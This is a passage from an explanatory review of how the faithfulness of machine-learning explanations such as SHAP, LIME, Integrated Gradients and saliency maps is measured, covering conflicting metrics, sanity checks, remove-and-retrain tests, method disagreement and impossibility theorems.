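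The evaluator has to fix *k*, because a rationale that names every feature gets the best possible result on both criteria but is uninformative. DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each collection. They also reported scores averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and the figures for film reviews above are averages of this kind.

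The other criteria in the table are variations. The area over the perturbation curve is the average fall in the score as the test disturbs more features in order of rank. The prediction gaps use random noise and count both rises and falls in the score. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores its pixels, most important first.

### How two criteria can prefer opposite explanations

Suppose the teacher's screen has room for one reason, and the university wants to show whichever is more faithful, "low quiz score" or "no forum posts". Removing the low quiz score does not lower the student's risk, while removing the lack of forum posts lowers it by 0.1, so "no forum posts" does better on comprehensiveness. But "low quiz score" does much better on sufficiency, because the risk is still 0.7 when the low quiz score is the only sign left, compared with 0.2 for the lack of forum posts alone.

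| Named features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low quiz score | 0 | 0.1 |
| No forum posts | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Low quiz score and few logins | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Low quiz score and no forum posts | 0.1 | 0 |

Making room for a second reason doesn't help. The last two rows show the same kind of reversal between pairs of features.

The criteria disagree because of the max term. If the risk were a plain sum, with a fixed amount for each sign, removing the named features would lower it by the amount they contribute, and keeping only those features would lower it by the amount the rest contribute. The two drops would always add up to the full gap of 0.7. The rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would then have the lowest sufficiency, and the criteria would always agree about which of two rationales is better. They can rank rationales differently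 only when features interact, which is common in complex models.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse the other two. They constructed a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on, then compared three lists of attributions for that one input. Each criterion preferred a different list:

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
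|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The model is not a freak, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

DeYoung and colleagues' results for trained networks also show reversals. In five of their seven collections, simple gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness but lost to them on sufficiency, though some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.217 against 0.226. The same method ranked first on both criteria in every collection, LIME in six and gradients in the other. So the choice of criterion may not matter much when one method is far ahead, but it can easily determine which of two close methods ranks higher.

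### One unfinished requirement or several different ones?

Shanklin and colleagues think the criteria disagree because the definition of faithfulness leaves three choices open. They write every criterion in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\,\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, ν specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ is the rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into a single number. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the record without the named features, and assesses it by the fall in the score, so there is nothing to combine. Infidelity uses random changes, assesses each by the squared error of the prediction (with a minus sign, so that higher is better), and takes the mean. Faithfulness correlation replaces the mean with a correlation. The area over the perturbation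 curve differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons.

They conclude from this that faithfulness is a single requirement that has not been fully specified. Whether an explanation is accurate depends on what it claims, and the words "low quiz score" do not make that clear. A teacher might take them to mean that the student's risk would be lower if she had done better on the quiz, which is false, or that the low score is enough by itself to put her at high risk, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency tests the second. On this view, people need to decide what readers will take an explanation to mean and then test that, rather than look for the one correct metric. Shanklin and colleagues would base that decision on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it, and they apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to rejected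 applicants.

The student might read the explanation in a third way, as saying that the reason on the screen is what got her flagged. None of the criteria above tests this directly, because they all track the score rather than the decision. "No forum posts" ranks highest on comprehensiveness, but she would still have been flagged if she had posted in the forum.

The argument for a single requirement is weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues admit only criteria that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. This excludes tests that retrain the model or examine its internals. They accept that someone could hold a rival conception of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses what the explanation describes.

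Two decision trees can illustrate that rival conception. Both reproduce the risk formula, but one checks the quiz score first and checks the logins only if the score was fine, while the other checks the logins first. The trees always give the same output, so by the first assumption Jacovi and Goldberg listed, they reason alike and should get the same explanation. But for the physics student, the first tree never checks the logins and the second never checks the quiz score, so anyone who cares about the computation would want a different explanation for each tree.

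Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) drew a bleaker conclusion from the disagreements, that the metrics were not measuring the same thing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, they tested several metrics on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using four attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector, which highlights outlines without regard to the network. When they altered the pixels that each method ranked highest, SHAP and a gradient method did best. When they altered the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should not change the network's score, the order reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. A third metric, which altered one pixel at a time, correlated only weakly with the highest-first results, from 0.00 for SHAP's maps to 0.34 for another method's.

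Shanklin and colleagues can explain much of this. Altering the top-ranked pixels tests whether the score depends on them, and altering the bottom-ranked ones tests whether the score stays the same without them, so low agreement between the tests is unsurprising. The edge detector's success is harder to explain, because a map that ignores the network can match the network's behaviour only by luck. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector succeeds because it gives its lowest ranks to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network could use. A good result on one criterion is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

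Tomsett and colleagues also found that each metric ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. The highest agreement across images was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. This could mean that the metrics are noisy, or that each method really is more faithful for some images than for others, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and said their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

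Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, concluded that the existing metrics are too unreliable for real use. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. For each image, they treated the pixels the tree had checked to reach its answer as the perfect explanation, then scored that explanation with four metrics. They expected a score of 1 on three of them, but faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79, a similar metric 0.78, and a version of the perturbation curve 0.22. The fourth, infidelity, should have been 0 but averaged 6, with values up to 481. With textured backgrounds, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and infidelity rose into the tens of millions.

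Part of this result depends on what they counted as a perfect explanation. For the tree that checks the student's quiz score first, their method would give "low quiz score and no forum posts". Those are exactly the features the tree checked, but the explanation's comprehensiveness is only 0.1, because the logins can stand in for the quiz score. Comprehensiveness tests how the output depends on the features, which is different from what the path through the tree records, so the low score doesn't mean the criterion has malfunctioned. Expecting a 1 on the perturbation curve is also too strict when the metric is a fall in the score, since the student's risk can't fall by more than 0.7 whichever features the explanation names. The collapse on textured backgrounds is more worrying. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to altered images that look like nothing in the training data, which is a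 fault in how the tests work in practice, not in the idea of faithfulness.

Tests of faithfulness also disagree about explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that two tests of whether language models' explanations were faithful gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four models on one set of questions. That is about as often as two coin tosses would differ. At least one test is inaccurate if both are meant to measure the same quantity, but if they correspond to different readings of the explanation, calling it "faithful" means little without saying which reading is meant.

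### Stability and intelligibility

Researchers usually treat two further properties as separate from faithfulness. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), for example, lists robustness and complexity as categories of their own. *Stability*, or robustness, means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure its absence by the largest change in the explanation within a distance *r* of the input:

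$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r}\bigl\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\bigr\|$$

An explanation that never changes, whatever the input, is perfectly stable but worthless. Moderate smoothing can still help. When Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over nearby inputs, stability rose and infidelity fell in most of their experiments.

Complexity stands in for *intelligibility*, which is how well the recipient can understand the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues measure it by how evenly the attributions spread over the features:

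$$\mu_C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The single-removal attributions for the physics student give all the weight to forum posts, so their complexity is 0, the lowest possible. Her Shapley values have a complexity of 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. The simplest explanation of her risk by this measure is also the one a teacher would most easily misread. Pinto and Paquette warn that such calculations are only a proxy for intelligibility, because they leave out what a particular user knows and needs.

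Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. They treat stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness, and plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility. They reason that an explanation is unlikely to reflect what the model does if it changes a lot between similar cases. They admit a possible exception for a badly overfitted model, which has learned the noise in its training data. Such a model may treat similar cases differently, and a faithful explanation of it would then be unstable.

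The risk formula suggests that the exception is wider than that. If the warning signs again vary by degree, one student without forum posts could have a quiz value of 1 and a logins value of 0.99, and another could have the reverse. Both have a risk of 0.8, but Integrated Gradients attributes 0.6 to the quiz score for the first student and 0.6 to the logins for the second. The attributions change this much between two almost identical students because the max term switches from one feature to the other at that point, not because the formula is overfitted. Stability is therefore better evidence of faithfulness for models whose behaviour changes gradually.

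Pinto and Paquette also seem to disagree with Jacovi and Goldberg about whether people can help to measure faithfulness. They recommend *forward simulation*, in which participants see an input and the explanation and predict the model's output. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the researcher compares these predictions with the model's outputs and doesn't ask participants to judge the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list this method among the existing ways to check how closely an explanation matches a model's decisions.

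Pinto and Paquette designed such a test for a neural network that detects students who "game the system" by exploiting a tutoring program to get answers without learning. Participants see a grid of five consecutive actions by a student, along with the patterns that the network has learned to associate with gaming, and predict whether it will flag the student. In a second task, they choose the one change to the grid that would reverse the network's answer. Participants who do well must have had an accurate explanation and understood it. If they do badly, the researcher can't tell whether the explanation was wrong or just hard to read. The grid labels its features only as v01 to v24 so that participants can't guess from what they know about students. These labels also prevent them from judging whether the patterns make sense, and they could get every answer right without knowing what the network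 is for.

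## Do the common methods pass tests of faithfulness?

Every common method passes some tests of faithfulness and fails others, and several tests have turned out to be faulty. Researchers ran the best-known experiments between 2018 and 2022, mostly on networks that classify photographs. Work from 2025 and 2026 has qualified some early conclusions and extended the tests to tables of data, weather forecasts and language models.

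### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map for a trained image network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this layer by layer, moving back towards the input, until no trained weights remained. In another experiment they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

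The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both experiments. GradCAM uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer looking for a fault would have seen the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

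Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries the image's structure into the map. But the signs of the attributions changed, which someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

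Later work made these verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that they depend on the task. When images contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues described a further problem in 2023. Two maps can remain similar even if the method responds to the weights, because the structure of the input survives the randomisation.

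The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical-image model that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 out of 1, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of their patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a new method called SplitLRP. Randomising the last three layers of a network left the rank correlation at about 1.00 but lowered a measure of visual similarity to around 0.5.

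A better design compares the result with a control. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting network and to five copies with random weights. The random copies' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's map, both for Hurricane Laura and for 100 other forecasts. So some of the similarity comes from the input and the network's architecture, but Integrated Gradients maps also reflect something the trained network learned. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also found moderate to high change in the explanations from all the methods it tested on three families of image network.

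Passing is still only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would pass easily, because its output would change whenever a weight changed.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

Comprehensiveness and similar criteria test the model on altered inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes or a student record with ten completed quizzes and no logins. The score may fall because the input is strange, whether or not the missing features mattered. LIME and SHAP also query the model on such inputs, so the problem affects the explanations as well as the tests.

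Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of clean photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

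Hooker and colleagues tested explanations with a method called *remove and retrain*. The researcher deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means that the deleted pixels were more important. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on image collections of objects, birds and food, and trained five networks for each setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

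Retraining removes one problem, but the test then examines a new model instead of the original. Suppose nearly every student with a low quiz score also logs in rarely. If the university deletes the quiz scores and retrains, the new model can use the logins and be almost as accurate. The test would then suggest that quiz scores were unimportant, even if the original model relied on nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features cause this problem and recommended testing at several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) made the more general objection that the method reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the model being explained.

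An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to defend retraining illustrates this objection. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which they considered a false result. With retraining, accuracy held up until they reached the four informative features. But all 16 features shared a noise term, so the original linear model could use the other 12 to subtract the noise from the informative four. If it did, it depended on those 12 features, and the drop in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that dependence.

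Remove and retrain also favours explanations of certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting a random half of each bird photograph without using any model. The retrained network was 71% accurate when they deleted scattered pixels but only 28% accurate when they deleted a single rectangle, because a large block is more likely to hide the bird. The test treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rate the rectangle far above the scattered pixels.

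They then blurred the maps of real methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, since it uses only the map, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect from smoothing the maps of the method it introduced. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the lead of those two variants may therefore come from the shape of the deleted regions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can even help the retrained network by acting as an extra cue.

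ROAD, a later variant, removes pixels differently to reduce such side effects, but smoothing improved its scores even more often, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Another remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible values, as conditional SHAP does, but this works only as well as those values can be estimated. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) keeps the original network and checks whether the score for a partly masked image still depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction. If it doesn't, the network has reached a similar answer using different features, and the score is poor evidence about how it made the original prediction.

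### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model when they know what it relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted *spurious cues*, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays made the network answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. The normal networks they used for comparison gave that answer less than 10% of the time.

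The test compared each method's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A faithful method's map should closely match the ideal map for the network that relies on the tag, but not for the normal network.

| Similarity to a map that marks only the tag | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
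| Hand X-rays, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it when the network did not. On dog photographs, gradients matched the ideal map better for the normal network. Guided backpropagation scored highest in every row, including the two where a high score is a false alarm. This fits the randomisation results, since a method that mostly traces outlines will highlight a conspicuous tag in any network. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

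An engineer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the two kinds of network produced maps with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that no method could conclusively reveal the problem, although the maps often did differ, since their scale counts anything up to 0.4 as weak similarity. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, so an unusual map would not tell her about the tag.

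The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. Explanations made people more cautious, but mostly did not lead them to reject the model.

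*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion about unknown cues. It proposes a different measure that works for all types of explainer, and finds that some may detect such cues. Newer benchmarks test more than a single cue. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) supplies models with known internal workings, each isolating one kind of behaviour, such as features that interact or cancel out. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ran a controlled benchmark on synthetic tabular data and found that no attribution method was best in every condition.

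### Recent scores on tables of data

Universities and banks mostly use tables of data, which the early tests neglected. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used 32 datasets to compare three methods of explaining logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model. *Feature ablation* is their name for single removal, and *Kernel SHAP* is the version of SHAP that samples feature combinations. The ranges below cover models from weak to strong, on cases that all the models classified correctly.

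| Method | Average faithfulness (1 is best) | Average change in the explanation after small changes to the input (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation scored highest on faithfulness, but the metric favours it because both perturb features in similar ways. A second metric, which removes features in order of rank, barely separated the methods. For the weakest models, the methods scored 0.632, 0.634 and 0.635.

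The comparison between SHAP and LIME is fairer. SHAP scored better on faithfulness and LIME on stability, but better settings might have changed these results. Both methods worked from only 200 altered copies of each case, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. LIME also used a very narrow neighbourhood, which Pereira and colleagues suspect hurt its scores.

LIME's stability did not carry over to another setting. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's random sampling made its explanations vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. When people's ages were sorted into bins, the change in SHAP's attribution for age had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the prediction, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. One likely reason for LIME's low correlation is that its coefficients measure slopes. If binning raises or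 lowers the prediction as a whole, the constant term in LIME's formula can absorb the shift, leaving the coefficient for age unchanged.

### When methods disagree

A developer who runs several explanation methods must decide what to do when they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, but did not expect the numbers assigned to each feature to match.

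Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top *k* features of two explanations. One of these measures the share of features that appear in both lists, and the other three measure the share that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using either rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that come in the same order.

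The earlier student has a quiz value of 1, a logins value of 0.8 and no forum posts. Single removal assigns 0.12 to the quiz score, 0.1 to forum posts and 0 to logins, while Shapley values assign 0.36 to the quiz score, 0.24 to logins and 0.1 to forum posts. Both methods rank the quiz score first, but single removal ranks forum posts second and Shapley values rank logins second. All four top-two measures are therefore 0.5, and so is the rank correlation. Pairwise agreement is 0.67 because the methods order two of the three pairs the same way.

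The study applied six methods to real data. One model used seven facts about each defendant to predict the risk category assigned by COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the facts in opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. With photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

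In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of the COMPAS model's predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input, a simpler relative of Integrated Gradients, in 7%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or the date of its paper. Another third were about whether the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which favors plausible explanations rather than faithful ones.

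Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

A conflict does not prove that either method is wrong, since the two may be measuring different things. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to two choices: how a method divides the effect of interacting features, and how it handles correlated features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. A university that replaced its early-warning system with an equally accurate one might therefore have to give the same flagged student a different reason.

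*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them. Developers would then not have to choose between explainers, but this would help with faithfulness only if agreement were a sign of faithfulness. *XALIGN* (2026) defends a moderate version of that assumption. It argues that when several methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one technique, though agreement does not prove that the pattern is correct or causal.

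### Testing SHAP by intervening inside a language model

An experiment from October 2026 gives a reason to doubt even the moderate form. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained a classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

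SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.256 with the measured effects of the interventions when the probe was linear, and 0.279 when it was a small neural network. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's raw weights had a much higher correlation for direction, 0.410. On the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects.

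The way the SHAP values were averaged partly explains the result for direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation in the review being explained and its average activation in a set of background reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 reviews from the same collection as the background set, so the differences nearly cancelled and the sign of the remainder depended largely on chance. When they used SHAP values for single reviews and considered only active features, the correlations for direction were positive but still weak, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one.

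The experiment also used SHAP to explain the probe but measured the effects of interventions on the language model. The probe may rely on a feature that accompanies praise in reviews but does not influence GPT-2's next word. SHAP could then describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. The low correlations are therefore mainly evidence against using an explanation of the probe to explain the language model.

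Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the internal features that had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, SHAP scored 0.520, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect.

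## What can a post-hoc explanation not show, even in principle?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, even though better methods might pass the tests that today's methods fail. If an explanation gave the same output as the model for every possible input, it would be a readable version of the model, and a university could use it instead of the original. So if the university still needs the original, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs.

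Rudin then considers an explanation that agrees with a black-box model 90% of the time. People who do not understand the model cannot tell which 10% of cases the explanation gets wrong, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

This last step does not follow for outputs, because anyone who can run both the model and its replica can check whether they agree about the physics student. But the two can give the same output for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to its scores with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that such a replica can predict the scores well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race. The company that owns COMPAS keeps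 it secret, so outsiders cannot check which features it uses. Rudin would call these replicas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) turns the first part of the argument into a theorem. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation with a shorter program must differ from the model on at least one input, since otherwise its program would also compute the model. This measure does not depend on how the developer built the model. A neural network with a million weights might compute the student-risk formula exactly, and the one-line formula would then explain it without error. In that case, Rudin would advise using the formula instead of the network. The theorem therefore matters for models that have no short equivalent.

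*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation remains faithful to the model for every population of inputs. Errors that may seem harmless because they affect only rare cases can become harmful if those cases become common. For example, if an explanation is wrong about a kind of student that a university rarely admits, and the university starts to admit many of them, the explanation's average error rises even though the model has not changed.

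### Exact statements about one decision

Rudin's argument applies to explanations meant to replicate the model, but many explanations have a narrower purpose. For example, an explanation might state that the model would flag any student with a low quiz score, regardless of her logins and forum posts. The formula puts all four kinds of student with low quiz scores above the threshold, so this statement is exactly true, and it is much simpler than the formula. It avoids Rudin's objection because it makes no prediction about students with good quiz scores. Rao likewise finds that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in the region they cover.

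An explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the reader needs. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Each map may correctly mark where the network found its evidence, but neither shows why those pixels count as evidence for its label.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much a correct local explanation can reveal about other cases. They assume that the person reading the explanation knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and its output for one case. They call an explanation *informative* if it lets that person rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, they prove that gradients are uninformative for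 differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is because it is always possible to change the model's predictions in tiny regions without changing the explanation. Collecting any finite number of such explanations does not help.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth. One is a perfect *anchor*, a rule such as "quiz mark below 40 and fewer than three logins" that guarantees the same decision for every case it covers. The other is a counterfactual known to be the nearest one, which guarantees that every closer case gets the original decision. This is good evidence that a partial explanation can be both exact and useful.

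The guarantee is hard to establish. With three yes-or-no signs, anyone can check the statement about low quiz scores. With 40, a rule that fixes three of them leaves about 137 billion combinations, so someone without access to the model's structure could not check them all. Counterfactual programs that take shortcuts cannot give the guarantee either. Günther and colleagues prove that, for complex models, a counterfactual without the guarantee is uninformative, and so is an anchor that holds in 99% of cases.

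Günther and colleagues set a very strict standard. A rule that holds 99% of the time fails it because a finite sample could consist entirely of exceptions, yet someone who relied on the rule would nearly always be right. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They worry more about high-stakes decisions, where people want reliable conclusions, and recommend also telling the recipient something about the model's simplicity, such as a limit on the depth of the tree. With suitable limits, all the methods they studied become informative. Their position is close to Rudin's, since they consider local explanations dependable only where the model is already fairly simple.

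### Why the same attribution can fit opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more specific limit. It applies to every attribution method that has two properties, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline:

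$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here μ is the baseline, which can be one input or many. Single removal is not complete, since its numbers for the physics student added up to less than the gap.

Some models are sums of functions that each use one feature. A method is *linear* if, for every such model, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

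These sound like reasonable demands, but together they allow the attribution to hide what the model does near the case. Suppose a model predicts a student's mark partly from the time she spends online, *t*, measured in units of ten hours a week. Compare two possible versions of that part:

$$f(t) = t \qquad\qquad g(t) = 4t - 3t^2$$

The baseline is *t* = 0 and the student is at *t* = 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at her value, so completeness gives time online an attribution of 1 in both. Linearity ensures this stays true when the model adds in other features. But at *t* = 1 the slope of *f* is 1 and the slope of *g* is 4 − 6 = −2, so a little more time online would raise her predicted mark under *f* and lower it under *g*, which peaks at *t* = 2/3. The attribution therefore cannot help her decide whether to spend more time online.

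The theorem extends this to any case, any feature and any two ways in which the output might respond near the feature's current value. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of the two responses the model has. Let *specificity* be the chance that her decision is right when the first response is the true one, and *sensitivity* the chance when the second is. Both refer to the model on which her rule does worst. Then

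$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule for reading the attribution can beat a coin toss, which scores 0.5 on each measure. The proof shows that for every attribution and every local response, a rich enough class of models contains one with both. Outside the range of interest, that model's output can rise or fall by whatever amount is needed to reach the required total.

"Rich enough" means that the class contains functions with the chosen response inside the range and straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but linear models do not, and the attributions give the right answer for them. The baseline must also include values outside the range. The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values, such as quiz marks and click counts, so it does not cover the yes-or-no warning signs.

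A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, so it is an unreliable basis for advice on what to change, which researchers call *recourse*. An auditor checking for spurious features, such as the hospital tag on the X-rays, would also be wrong to assume that the model ignores any feature with an attribution of zero. The function 4*t* − 4*t*² is 0 at both *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, so its attribution is 0, yet its slope at 1 is −4. Bilodeau and colleagues found this inference in research on cancer trials, where researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

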